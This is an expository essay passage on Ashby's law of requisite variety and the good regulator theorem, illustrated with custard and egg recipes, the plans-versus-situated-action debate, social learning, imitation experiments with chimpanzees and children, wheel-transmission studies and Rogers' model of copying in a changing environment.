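Ashby uses "design" broadly enough to include a mechanic making a bicycle, a mathematician programming a computer and genes determining the form of a heart. In each case, many outcomes are possible and only one occurs. In his radio examples, a buyer chooses one of three sets in a shop, a designer chooses one of three possible circuits, and an owner switches a set to one of its three built-in circuits. Each person selects one possibility from three, which takes 1.58 bits. To make the amount of selection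 easier to see, Ashby suggests imagining that the designer does the whole job by telephone, so that we can measure how much information he sends.

The owner with the switch only needs to turn it and listen, and doesn't need to know anything about circuits. Ashby counts this as design too, so whoever selects a good regulator may have no model of how it works.

A designer who understands eggs might select the cook's actions by working out the policy in advance. The selection might also come from a written instruction or a teacher, but these pass on a selection that somebody has already made, so we still have to ask where that selection came from.

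Ashby argues that making a regulator is itself an act of regulation, because it means getting the right machine despite all the ways of getting a wrong one. A regulator therefore has to come from another regulator, and he asks whether this regress reduces his whole position to absurdity. He thinks it doesn't, because natural selection has favoured regulators throughout the history of life and can produce the first ones without a maker. He compares inborn characteristics, such as growing teeth in many species, to chess openings that have proved themselves over many games.

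Trial and error can also produce a policy that nobody had beforehand. Ashby describes a machine in which one part vetoes each state that another part settles into, until the second part reaches an acceptable state and stays there. Testing whole policies this way would be hopelessly slow, but the cook can deal with each state separately, because what works in s1 doesn't depend on what the cook does in s2. If the cook can recognise the four states and remembers which actions have failed, finding a policy that always works will spoil at most seven custards, one in s1 and two in each of the other states.

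Ashby calls systems that divide into independent parts in this way reducible, and he thinks regulation would be impossible in a world without them. He imagines a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values. There are about 10⁷⁰ combinations, far too many to try. If each input affects only its own part of the machine, one can set each input separately, in at most 1,250 tries altogether.

This shortcut requires a goal that one can check in each state. A cook who wants smooth custard knows that a lumpy one is a failure, but a cook who only wants the same custard every time, as in the theorem, can't tell from the first lumpy one whether to change anything.

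The only remaining option is chance. Ashby notes that people often use it to finish a selection, as when a couple choosing a car narrow the choice to two models and toss a coin. Here the choice between the two smooth policies can safely be left to chance. If the whole 5.3-bit selection is left to chance, the result is a bad policy about 39 times in 40.

### A small specification and a larger regulator

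Ashby argues that a designer, or an animal's genes, need not supply every bit of the final policy, because most disturbances recur. Anyone who wants them dealt with can either respond each time or build a machine once to do it.

His example is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, which is one bit of selection, so a year of corrections takes 36,500 bits. He supposes that building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits. The builder therefore gets about 36 times as much selection as building the thermostat required. The rest comes from the water, whose temperature determines the direction of each correction.

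Ashby calls this amplification, but he notes that the law of requisite variety rules out getting more regulation from nothing, just as the conservation of energy does for power. A crane driver can lift a locomotive with one hand because coal supplies the power. Ashby compares amplifiers in general to a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father lifts them for him.

The gain can be much greater when one regulator builds another. If genes specified an animal's responses directly, the animal would respond in those ways all its life. In mammals, according to Ashby, the genes instead build a first regulator, R₁, in the embryo's brain. R₁ has no immediate benefit, but from birth it acts on the cerebral cortex to develop a second regulator, R₂, which by adulthood is better than anything the genes could have specified directly. The improvement comes from random variation and the environment.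 Ashby's homeostat, a machine that finds its own stable settings, shows a simple version of this process. One part acts on another until the second part is stable, with its needles at the centre. The second part then corrects disturbances to the needles itself.

A cook might similarly start with only a liking for smooth custard and a tendency to try something else after a failure. Neither refers to s1 or action a. Through trial and error with a particular stove and pan, they lead to a policy that always works, and on a different stove they would lead to a different policy. The cook does start with a specification, but it specifies how to find a policy rather than the policy itself.

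### Does the source have to last?

The argument makes it hard to believe that a policy could work over a wide range of circumstances unless something had selected it. But it doesn't support Conant and Ashby's claim that the selection must have included building a model, since the radio owner's switch shows that someone can select a regulator without building one. The need for selection also doesn't show that a record of the policy still exists when the regulator acts, or that the regulator uses it, and a stored specification would require both.

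The 5.3 bits measure a selection from a set of possibilities, and Ashby warns against treating them as information that must be somewhere in the cook. He says we can't use the measure to find how much design is in a finished machine without reference to what the machine might have been. In one exercise, he asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is about 50,000 bits if the stamp is considered as 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, but 1.58 bits if the Queen chose the same stamp from three submitted designs.

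The custard figure varies in the same way. If we add the tin as a fourth action, there are 256 possible policies, and 24 of them always give smooth custard. Selecting one of these takes only 3.4 bits, even though a cook who follows a, a, b, b hasn't changed.

The source of the selection may also have disappeared. A designer can destroy the drawings once the machine is running. Natural selection eliminates animals with worse responses and leaves no record of those responses. A machine that has found a good setting by trial and error can keep using it after every trace of the failed attempts is gone.

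Sometimes no specification of the policy ever existed apart from the regulator. Suppose a taster rejects any custard that isn't smooth, and after each rejection the cook changes what they do in the state in which they made that custard. The taster's standard leads the cook to a good policy, but it doesn't specify which action goes with which state, and the taster may never have seen the kitchen.

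If the selection happened last year and the cook still gets the custard right today, today's cook must differ from one who would get it wrong. This is the strongest argument for stored specifications, but the difference could be a recipe in a drawer, a memory, a habit or the way a machine is put together. Ashby allows for this range when he says that a regulator can come into existence as "a formula for behaving" inside the organism that wants the regulation, or as a material machine that the organism builds. A machine that makes custard with fixed linkages between its sensors and its burner may contain no recipe to read, but it needs as much selection as a cook with a recipe if both started from the same 81 policies.

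## Recipes and the cook who follows them

A recipe is a convenient example of a stored specification because anyone can read it and check which decisions it settles. In *An ethnography of reason*, Tenenberg (2025) cooked a grilled cheese sandwich from the first recipe in a web search and recorded what he did. The recipe has three ingredients and one paragraph of directions. The table sorts the recipe's parts by which decisions they settle. The sandwich recipe has no branches, so the row on branches uses the instructions for soft-boiled eggs in Modernist Cuisine's *The Secret to the Perfect Soft-Boiled Egg* (2013).

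| Part | Example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | white bread, butter, Cheddar | a state to check before starting |
| Ordered step | put the bread in the pan, buttered side down | an action |
| Condition | grill until lightly browned | a target to sense |
| Tolerance | "medium" heat, "generously" buttered | an action, within a range |
| Option | boil for 15–30 seconds less if you like loose whites | a branch |
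| Description of the result | the title and a photograph | a target to sense at the end |

The list of ingredients also makes the rest of the recipe easier to write. Directions for sliced white bread don't have to cover dense rye from the freezer. In Ashby's terms, the list reduces the variety of the disturbances, so a cook who uses the listed ingredients needs fewer different actions.

With the instruction "until lightly browned", the cook judges the bread by its colour rather than by the clock, so the instruction still works on a cool stove, where the bread takes longer. Modernist Cuisine's egg recipe gives a time of three and a half minutes in rapidly boiling water, with up to 30 seconds more or less depending on how firm you like the white. This branch changes which outcomes count as good according to the cook's taste, but it doesn't help the cook handle disturbances, such as those in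 a different kitchen.

How much a step can vary depends on the dish. According to ChemistryViews, the timing isn't very critical for a hard-boiled egg, but every fraction of a minute matters for a soft-boiled one.

### Boiling by the clock and frying by eye

*Healthcare information systems* contrasts two kinds of control by comparing two ways of cooking an egg. People boil an egg by a rule, cooking it for the time known to give the firmness they want. They fry an egg by watching several things at once, turning the heat up or down, and perhaps shaking the pan to find out more. The paper calls the frying method dynamic control and describes it as robust when the context changes, whereas the boiling rule needs adjusting after a meaningful change in altitude.

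The cook with the clock is also a regulating agent, but hardly a dynamic control model, because nothing that happens to the egg changes what the cook does. If the egg heats more slowly than usual, this cook still takes it out at the usual time, whereas the cook at the frying pan would notice and wait.

People boil eggs by the clock because the shell hides the white and the yolk. The cook can't see the state of the system, so they use time as a substitute. Physics Today's *obtaining the perfectly boiled egg* (2006) relayed a newspaper report of eggs with heat-sensitive ink on the shell, which would become visible when the egg was ready. The cook could then watch the egg instead of the clock, but would still be relying on a substitute, because the ink is on the outside and the yolk is in the middle.

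### An egg at 1,500 metres

Charles Williams, a physicist at the University of Exeter, worked out a formula that shows how far wrong the rule can go. Williams, in *The Science of Boiling an Egg*, treats the egg as a uniform sphere that goes straight into boiling water. He counts it as ready when the edge of the yolk reaches 63°C. Solving the equation for the spread of heat through the sphere gives the cooking time:

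t = [M^(2/3) c ρ^(1/3) / (K π² (4π/3)^(2/3))] × ln[0.76 (T_egg − T_water) / (T_yolk − T_water)].

Here M is the egg's mass, c its specific heat capacity, ρ its density and K its thermal conductivity. With Williams's values for the last three, and M in grams, the time in seconds is

t = 27.05 × M^(2/3) × ln[0.76 (T_egg − T_water) / (T_yolk − T_water)].

The power is 2/3 because the time heat takes to travel inwards grows with the square of the radius, while the mass grows with its cube.

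At sea level, water boils at 100°C, and a 57 g egg from a fridge at 4°C takes 272 seconds to cook. At higher altitudes, the air pressure is lower, so water boils at a lower temperature. An egg-timing app on the personal site neutralkaon approximates this as a drop of one degree for every 300 metres, which gives a boiling point of 95°C at 1,500 metres. The same egg takes 309 seconds there.

A cook at 1,500 metres who keeps to 272 seconds will take the egg out when the edge of the yolk is at about 60°C. Fresh egg white sets between 62°C and 65°C, so the white next to the yolk will still be runny. The egg needs another 37 seconds, which is more than the largest adjustment that Modernist Cuisine suggests for taste.

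One remedy is to add a second boiling time to the recipe, 309 seconds at 1,500 metres. The policy then has two entries. This is cause control, so the cook has to know the altitude.

The cooking time depends on the egg's size and starting temperature as well as the altitude. Williams gives four minutes for a 47 g egg and five for a 67 g egg, both from the fridge. An egg at room temperature needs about a minute less. A recipe covering three sizes, two storage temperatures and two altitudes would need twelve entries. Very fresh eggs also take longer, so distinguishing them from older ones would raise the number to twenty-four.

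The formula can replace all these entries, and it can also predict what happens at cooking times other than the recommended ones. The 60°C above came from using it to work out the effect of a cooking time that was wrong for the altitude. This makes the formula a small world model as well as a source of instructions. The table contains only the instructions, so it can't be used to make such predictions.

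The formula isn't a very accurate world model on a mountain, however. Williams quotes Edward Brooks, who reportedly needed five minutes to cook a "three-minute egg" at Mount Washington Observatory, 1,917 metres up. That is two-thirds longer than at sea level, but the formula gives an increase of only about a fifth for an egg kept indoors. Even for an egg that starts at the temperature of the mountain air, Williams's graph shows an increase of only about 50% at 2,000 metres. He thinks the problem is probably the formula's single temperature of 63°C. Egg sets through chemical reactions that go faster as it gets hotter, so an egg in cooler water has to reach a higher temperature to set in a similar time. A cook who used the formula to adjust for altitude might still undercook the egg.

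The instruction to cook an egg "until set" accounts for altitude, size, storage and freshness without listing them, and for mistakes in the formula. The cook carries on until the egg is set, so nobody has to foresee why it might take longer. A thermostat uses feedback in much the same way. But the cook must recognise a set white and be able to see it, which means opening a boiled egg. Overshooting is also harder to correct in cooking than in heating a room, because a cook who notices too late can't uncook the egg.

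### What happened to the sandwich

Tenenberg's method comes from Eric Livingston, who calls it an ethnography of reason. A person carries out a task they already know how to do and describes it in close detail from their own point of view. Livingston's cases include jigsaws, origami and mathematical proofs. Tenenberg's task was making a grilled cheese sandwich. He had cooked professionally for three years, and grilled cheese was on the menu during the first. He used a still camera and two video recorders, spoke his thoughts aloud when he noticed them, and wrote his account within a few hours.

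He departed from the recipe almost at once, making one sandwich instead of two. He used rye bread, about half as thick as ordinary slices but much denser, and Swiss cheese instead of Cheddar, because those were what he had at home. He buttered both slices before starting, although the recipe has the cook butter the second one later. He held his hand over the pan to check the heat, decided it was too low, and turned up the flame. One slice of cheese looked like too little, so he added another.

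Then he saw that with so much cheese on such dense bread, the bread would burn before the cheese melted. He turned the heat down and put a lid on the pan, which isn't in the recipe. In the recipe, the second slice of bread goes on straight after the cheese, but he left it off because he thought it would shield the cheese from the heat under the lid. After a little over a minute he smelled burning and lifted a corner of the bread. It was browner than he wanted but still good, and the cheese had melted. He added the second slice, flipped the sandwich, turned down the flame when the pan smoked, and ended up with crisp bread and melted cheese.

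Most of the recipe's actions changed, but its two targets, browned bread and melted cheese, did not. Tenenberg could tell the lid was a good idea only because he knew what he was trying to achieve. A recipe that gave only times and movements would not have helped once he changed the bread.

Using the lid also required a prediction. Tenenberg says that a single solution came to mind, along with a feeling for how it would turn out, and that he didn't search a tree of possible actions or run a detailed mental simulation. Whatever the mechanism was, he predicted what would happen if he left the pan alone and if he covered it, before he tried either with this sandwich. A world model makes such predictions possible, and he couldn't have got them from the recipe.

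He lists many other things the recipe leaves out. The pan goes on a burner, the right way up, and stays there. "Medium" heat depends on the stove. The "skillet bottom" means the inside surface, not the underside. He also didn't have to remember how far he had got. Even after a phone call, he could have worked out what to do next by looking at whether the bread was buttered and whether the pan was empty.

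The example is one experienced cook's description of one sandwich, and he set out to show that people don't follow instructions the way computers run programs. Someone who had never used a stove might follow the recipe much more closely, but would still have to decide what counts as medium heat.

### Whether plans determine actions

Tenenberg's sandwich is a small example of an older dispute about how plans relate to action. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had assumed that people act by carrying out plans. Miller, Galanter and Pribram had stated this assumption in 1960, writing that a plan is, for an organism, essentially the same as a program for a computer. Suchman argues instead that people use plans as resources for thinking about what to do or explaining what they have done, and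 that plans don't determine what people do.

Suchman begins with two navigators described by the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European charts a course in advance and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the boat. He can point to the island at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman claims that even the European really steers like the navigator from Truk, because someone has to respond to the actual sea, and that the chart makes the European's account of the voyage tidier.

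Suchman argues that a more complete plan would not necessarily leave less to the person carrying it out, citing an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel set his students. They had to write down a short conversation and, next to it, what the speakers had understood each other to mean. Garfinkel kept asking for more accuracy, and the work grew until the students gave up and called it impossible. Suchman concludes that there had never been a finished list of background assumptions to copy out, because each explanation created more to explain. A recipe writer who tried to define "medium", "brown" and "flip" for every kitchen would have the same problem.

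Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, applied the argument to artificial intelligence. They reject the view they call "plan-as-program" in favour of their own, "plan-as-communication". Their main example is a set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions didn't mention a detour round a fence or a missing street sign at one of the crossings, yet three people who didn't know the area all found the station. They could see the fence when they got to it. Agre and Chapman accept that a planner who foresees a particular, detectable problem can add a conditional branch, as the altitude line does for the egg. Without that branch, a program-like plan fails and somebody has to make a new plan.

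A recipe can determine some of what a cook does, so Suchman's conclusion can be taken too far. In a line from the 1987 book version, which opens Svein's lecture notes *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (2023), she calls it wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions, just as it would be absurd to say that a map controlled a traveller. But if someone changes 272 seconds to 309 in the egg recipe, a cook who uses it will take the egg out later, even though the recipe doesn't determine everything the cook does. In the sandwich recipe, the same kind of change would often have made no difference, because Tenenberg was watching the pan.

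Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defend the view that people are symbol systems, which store symbols in memory and use them to produce actions. They deny that such a system has to follow a plan blindly. It can continually take in information, process it, and act, with or without a long-term plan. They accept that the system's picture of the world may be incomplete or wrong. A programmer could easily handle the instruction "until lightly browned" with a loop that checks the bread and, if it isn't brown, waits and checks again.

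They also point out that the theory makes no general assumption about which mental processes are conscious. This weakens one of Tenenberg's arguments, because his brain could have been following stored rules even though he didn't notice himself reasoning when he turned down the heat under the smoking pan.

The older planning programs come closer to the picture Suchman criticises. By her account, the program that monitored Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute, tracked the progress of the plan rather than the robot's real movements. It assumed that each move had worked, with a small margin of error, and used a camera to find the robot's position only when the estimated errors had built up. A cook who boiled eggs by the clock and occasionally opened one would work the same way. This was a weakness, but a program can correct it by sensing more often.

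Clancey replies in *Situated Action* that Vera and Simon confuse processes in the brain with the representations that people read and handle, such as a journal article. A recipe is clearly a representation of this second kind. Tenenberg reread his recipe, found his place in it and decided that one of its steps was wrong for his sandwich. Vera and Simon may be right that a program could do everything he did, but the recipe on his counter was not that program. If his brain contained such a program, it must have included much more than the recipe. If it included rules for applying the recipe, we would still have to explain how he applied those rules.

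A system can also work without a plan and still have a specification of how to act. Agre and Chapman built Pengi, a program that plays a video game without making or using plans. It reacts to what is on the screen from moment to moment through a fixed network of logic, which they wired to determine which action goes with which circumstance. When Pengi did silly things, they explained that they hadn't yet wired it for those situations.

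### One recipe in several kitchens

In *Modelling in the contexts of verification and design*, the computer scientist Angelika Mader uses cooking to explain how to design control for industrial equipment. Her method shows how much someone has to add to a recipe before a machine could carry it out. She describes the kitchen and the recipe separately. The kitchen is a collection of equipment, such as pans, knives and ovens. The recipe is a collection of elementary steps, each with its timing, its place in the sequence, the conditions that must hold before it, and those that hold after it. The same recipe can be used in different kitchens, and one kitchen may allow several ways of carrying it out.

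The designer then assigns each step to a piece of equipment, and the step takes on that equipment's limits. For example, "Preheat the skillet" takes longer with a heavy iron pan than with a thin steel one. Next, the order specifies which dishes must be ready and when, and a scheduler looks for a sequence of steps that the kitchen can carry out in time. Finally, the designer writes a piece of control for each step and combines the pieces according to the schedule. Mader warns that finding the schedule is hard, especially when the steps depend on each other in many ways.

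For example, a cook with one small pan has to make two grilled cheese sandwiches one after the other, while a cook with a wide griddle can make both at once. The steps for each sandwich are the same, but the schedules differ. The last sentence of Tenenberg's recipe, an instruction to repeat the process with the remaining bread and cheese, is a schedule for a small pan. He found it odd that a recipe should include this, and in Mader's scheme the recipe would leave it out.

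Her method is good but limited evidence for the plan-as-program side. It shows that a designer can write down much of what a cook normally supplies, as long as the equipment is known in advance. The resulting specification is far longer than the recipe and fits only one kitchen. The method also requires someone to have already defined the steps and their conditions precisely enough for a machine to test them, which could be most of the work for a condition like "lightly browned" bread.

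### The recipe as a model of the kitchen

A recipe saves the cook from finding out by trial and error which ingredients go together, in what order to combine them and when to stop. The cook supplies the senses and skills to carry it out, works out what the words refer to in their kitchen, and makes up a new step when the written ones don't fit.

The recipe contains very little about the kitchen. Suchman distinguishes a model in the strict sense, which has the same structure as what it represents, from a map, which leaves out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. She thinks a plan is more like a map, and that its user has to work out how it corresponds to the actual circumstances. The sandwich recipe fits this description well, since it mentions a pan and medium heat but no burner, lid or steam.

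Conant and Ashby's definition gives a different answer because it applies to the cook's actions, not to the written recipe. A cook who boils every egg for 272 seconds does the same thing in every kitchen, so the actions are a constant function of the kitchen's state. With the altitude line, the cook boils an egg for 272 seconds at sea level and 309 seconds at 1,500 metres. The written times now carry some information about the two kitchens, and a reader with Williams's formula could work out from the 309 seconds that water boils at 95°C in the higher one.

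The instruction "until set" works in both kitchens, but it contains no information about the altitude. Someone who timed the cook could learn something about it, because the cook would cook the egg for longer at 1,500 metres, without necessarily knowing why.

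## Learning how to act from other people

An apprentice who learns to make custard by watching has no written recipe to consult. If the apprentice can make it alone a week later, they must have retained something from watching. *Social Learning Theory* (Bandura, 1971) gives an account of what they retain. Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, thought that people learn most of what they do from example, because trial and error is slow and sometimes fatal.

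The word "model" has two senses here. It usually means the person the learner imitates, so the cook is the apprentice's model. But Bandura also writes about matching a performance to a "symbolic model", which is the representation the learner has formed. The cook at work is a dynamic control model, and the apprentice's representation is a static one. It is clearer to call the person the *demonstrator* and the representation the *guide*.

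### From watching to doing

Bandura divides learning by observation into four processes: attention, retention, reproduction and motivation. Attention comes first because the apprentice has to notice what matters, such as the cook lowering the flame when the milk starts to burn, and being in the same kitchen doesn't ensure this. According to Bandura, people learn most from those they spend time with, and they watch someone more closely if they like the person or the person's behaviour gets results.

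Bandura thinks learners form the guide in the second process, retention, when they store what they have seen as images and words. In his example, a learner can try to remember a route someone else has walked by picturing the streets, but will do better to remember a string of turns such as RLRRL. He writes that these "memory codes serve as guides" when the learner later reproduces the behaviour. The five letters are a stored specification that picks out one of 32 possible routes. They contain no distances or street names, so the walker can't use them to work out a detour if roadworks close the third street.

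Next, the learner has to turn the guide into movements. An apprentice who has never separated an egg will struggle, however well they remember the cook doing it. Bandura also mentions a child who has learned how to drive by watching but is too short to operate the controls. Golfers and swimmers can't easily compare their movements with the guide because they can't see themselves move. Most first attempts are rough, and learners then correct them.

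Motivation determines whether the learner uses the guide. An apprentice might know how to make custard for years but make it only when someone offers to pay. Bandura therefore separates learning from performance. Miller and Dollard (in 1941) and later Skinner held that a learner has to perform the imitated action and get a reward for it to learn it. Bandura replies that people often watch something and first do it weeks later. They neither act nor get a reward while watching, and the demonstrator is gone by the time they act. He compares this to drawing one's car from memory.

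Bandura also proposes a test in which someone watches a demonstrator go through a maze and then reports the sequence of turns. He didn't run this experiment, saying only that it would "undoubtedly" work, but he cites others in which people described new behaviour quite accurately after watching it and often performed it without a mistake at the first attempt. Their descriptions are better evidence of a stored specification than regular behaviour is, because the learners state the rule themselves. This doesn't prove that the rule they state guides their actions. However, Bandura reports that people who code what they see as words, labels or vivid images learn and remember it better than people who simply watch, so the coding seems to help.

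People can also learn to do something without being able to say what it is. Bandura describes experiments by Hefferline and colleagues, who rewarded adults for muscular responses that were too small for them to notice but could be detected with an electronic amplifier. The responses became much more frequent while the rewards lasted. The experimenters could have written down the rule for earning a reward, but none of the participants could identify what they were doing to earn one.

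Bandura doubts that anyone could learn a complicated rule in this way. In his example, the learner hears a word and has to answer with the number you get by subtracting the number of letters from 97, dividing by 3 and multiplying by 5. For "custard", the answer is 150. A learner who knows the rule can answer correctly for new words, but can't tell from the rule why anyone would want these numbers.

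### Copying a useless step

A learner can copy a routine without knowing which steps matter. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) tested whether chimpanzees and children leave out a step when they can see that it is useless.

Horner and Whiten built two boxes, one opaque and one clear. Each had food inside and two holes, one on top behind a bolt and one at the front behind a door. The food lay at the bottom of a tube that started at the front hole, and a barrier under the top hole kept any tool away from it. A human demonstrator hit the bolt, removed it and pushed a rod into the top hole, then opened the door and used the rod to pull the food out through the front. Only the actions at the front were necessary. The food was out of sight in both boxes, but anyone looking at the clear one could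 see the rod hit the barrier.

Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda took part. Each watched three demonstrations and then had three attempts, with another demonstration before the second and third. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, they repeated this with the other box. Sixteen children aged three and four, from nurseries in Scotland, did the same task for a sticker. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

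| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step and mostly dropped it once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box hardly ever used the top hole, even when they moved on to the opaque one. Horner and Whiten think these chimpanzees may have carried over what they had learned about the barrier. In two further tests, the same animals chose between two rakes, only one of which could reach the food, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They chose correctly in a median of 80% of trials when the rakes differed in whether they would touch the food, and 75% when they differed in whether a transparent barrier was in the way.

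Poking sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees, so they may have learned only where to poke. There is some evidence that they copied in more detail. Half of them saw the demonstrator lift the door, and half saw the demonstrator slide it. The first group lifted it in a median of 96% of cases and the second in 33%. But even if they learned only where to poke, the chimpanzees with the opaque box poked a rod into a hole where it did nothing, because they had seen someone do it. They still got the food in most cases.

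The children copied the useless step with both boxes, although the experimenter had left the room and told them that she couldn't see what they did. They probably didn't do so out of ignorance, since Horner and Whiten cite other studies in which children of this age could tell which parts of a device mattered. In one of these, by Want and Harris, three-year-olds left out a wrong move after the demonstrator said "Oops". Horner and Whiten suggest that children who saw the full routine three times without an "Oops" took all of it to be intentional. Culture also makes a difference. In a comparison Heyes cites in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, children in Vanuatu copied sequences of actions, including useless steps, more faithfully than children in the United States.

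So we learn little about what a child understands from seeing them perform the useless step. Two children might follow the same policy, one because they think the top hole matters, and the other because they know it doesn't but assume that this is how people open the box.

Conant and Ashby's criterion doesn't penalise the extra step either. If a child always pokes the top hole first and then gets the sticker, the outcome entropy is zero, and the policy is as simple, in their sense, as going straight to the front.

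Chimpanzees can also find a policy on their own without understanding why it works. In *Learning from other's mistakes*, Horner and Whiten (2007) tested chimpanzees and children with a tube containing a trap, where moving a reward the wrong way loses it. Two of the six chimpanzees found a strategy that worked, but showed no evidence of representing how the trap caused the loss. Seeing a demonstrator make mistakes as well as succeed didn't help either group.

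### A wheel that got faster

Copying can also improve a technique if each learner keeps what works and changes a little. In 2019, researchers in Lille tested whether this requires anyone to understand the technique. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, who later repeated the study in Gothenburg, call it the Lille experiment in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024).

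The task was to make a wheel roll one metre down a sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 combinations. The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Weights close to the hub reduce the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Moving the top and right-hand weights outwards shifts the centre of mass and gives the wheel a better start, so the best wheel has to balance the two effects.

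Fourteen chains of five participants did this version of the task. Each participant had five attempts, and everyone after the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Participants then looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there was no difference.

The wheels got faster along the chains. The first participants' wheels averaged about 124 metres per hour on the last attempt, or about 29 seconds for the metre. The fifth participants' wheels averaged about 146 metres per hour, or 25 seconds, and the fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. Scores on the test hardly changed, from 4.6 out of 10 for the first participants to 4.5 for the fifth. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 3.3.

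In another fourteen chains, participants could also write a short theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only six of the 56 participants who inherited one got a theory that covered both effects. Participants who inherited a theory about the moment of inertia tended to do better on questions about it and worse on questions about the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. Participants whose theory covered only one effect also tried a narrower range of wheels, so they had less chance to discover the other.

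### Did the participants understand more than the test showed?

Osiurak and Reynaud argue in *The elephant in the room* that research on how technology accumulates has concentrated on social skills, such as teaching and imitation, and neglected technical ones. They were working on this argument in Lyon when the Lille experiment came out. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, one of the Lyon team recalls how they found a possible fault in the test, which was that "no difference" was always a wrong answer. Participants who expected all three answers to be right equally often would choose it about a third of the time and lose those points.

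This would lower everyone's score, but would hide only part of an improvement. If participants went from knowing six answers to knowing nine, they would still improve from four correct answers to six. But the Lille estimate wasn't precise enough to exclude a small improvement. Its 95% interval for the change per generation ran from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25, so a gain of one correct answer over the whole chain remained possible.

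The Lyon team built their own wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the "no difference" option. They also tested a control group who had no experience with the wheel. They reported in 2021 that understanding did improve along with the wheel. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in a follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, and the solutions in different chains became more alike over the generations.

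Parallel improvements in understanding and wheel speed don't show which caused the other. Understanding may help people build faster wheels, but someone who inherits two fast wheels also has better examples to learn from. Högberg and colleagues take the Lyon results to show that people can improve their technical reasoning by reproducing a predecessor's work.

Högberg and colleagues' own experiment had 90 participants in 18 chains. They kept the test's ten pairs of wheels but removed the "no difference" option. The wheels got faster again, and test scores rose slightly, but participants with higher scores didn't build faster wheels. The researchers concluded that the original test was flawed for a different reason: it asked participants to compare wheels, when they had practised building them. They also marked the written theories out of four, and the marks rose by about 0.4 points per generation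 over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels.

The theories are an imperfect measure too. Each participant after the first had read the previous theory before writing their own, so they could copy a good sentence just as they could copy a good setting. The last participants in each chain wrote worse theories, which Högberg and colleagues attribute to a lack of motivation, since these participants knew that nobody would use what they wrote.

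The three experiments support the claim that people can get close to the best wheel without a correct and complete account of what makes it fast. None of them shows that people improved the wheel with no understanding at all. The Lille participants did better than chance on the test, and they didn't try settings at random. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History points out that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the students avoided changes that would have slowed the wheel down.

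Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "causal understanding". Heyes, replying to Osiurak and two co-authors, notes that they sometimes equate causal understanding with technical reasoning and sometimes treat technical reasoning as one kind of causal understanding. She also asks whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or just ordinary thinking about physical objects. Brain scans may not settle this. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* reports activity in a particular brain network when people watch toolmaking, but Heyes argues that a specialised brain area can carry out a general kind of thinking.

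### What this means for the theorem

Heyes also criticises researchers who emphasise copying. Many of them define it as seeing some behaviour and producing matching behaviour, and deliberately leave open what happens in between. Conant and Ashby's black-box definition of a model likewise refers only to inputs and outputs. A participant who copies a fast setting every time meets that definition, even if they know nothing about moments of inertia.

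The wheel experiments therefore don't refute Conant and Ashby's theorem, in which the "model" is only the policy h. They are evidence against citing the theorem as proof that successful action requires understanding. They also weaken Conant and Ashby's claim that anyone who has succeeded at regulation must have built a model along the way. If "model" means a policy, the claim is true of the Lille participants but almost uninformative. Most of those who wrote a theory had no model if the word means a correct account of how the system works.

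But the wheel task is a very easy case of regulation. The track and the wheel stayed the same, so a participant needed only one good setting, not a different one for each circumstance. The box was equally predictable. Neither experiment shows that people could acquire a policy for thousands of circumstances by copying others, without learning something about how the system works. In Bandura's number task, for instance, someone could memorise the answers for a few dozen words, but for the whole dictionary it would be far easier to learn the rule.

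### When a copied policy goes out of date

A copied setting works only while the track stays the same. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model of copying in a changing environment, and its result surprised people who thought copying must be good for a population.

In a simple version of the model, one action is right in each generation and gives a benefit b, while all other actions give none. Between generations, the environment changes with probability u, and when it does, the old action stops working. Individual learners always find the right action, but learning reduces their benefit by c, to b − c. Copiers avoid this reduction and imitate a random member of the previous generation, who may be an individual learner or another copier.

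Let p be the share of copiers and q the probability that a copier has the right action. For a copier to be right, the environment must have stayed the same, and the person they copied must have been right:

q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq].

Solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / [1 − p(1 − u)].

Suppose the right action earns 10 points, learning it takes away 2, and the environment changes in one generation out of ten. An individual learner always ends up with 8. The table shows how the copiers do as they become more common.

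| Share of copiers | Chance that a copier is right | Copier's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 90% | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 87% | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 56% | 80% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 69% | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 47% | 4.7 | 5.1 |

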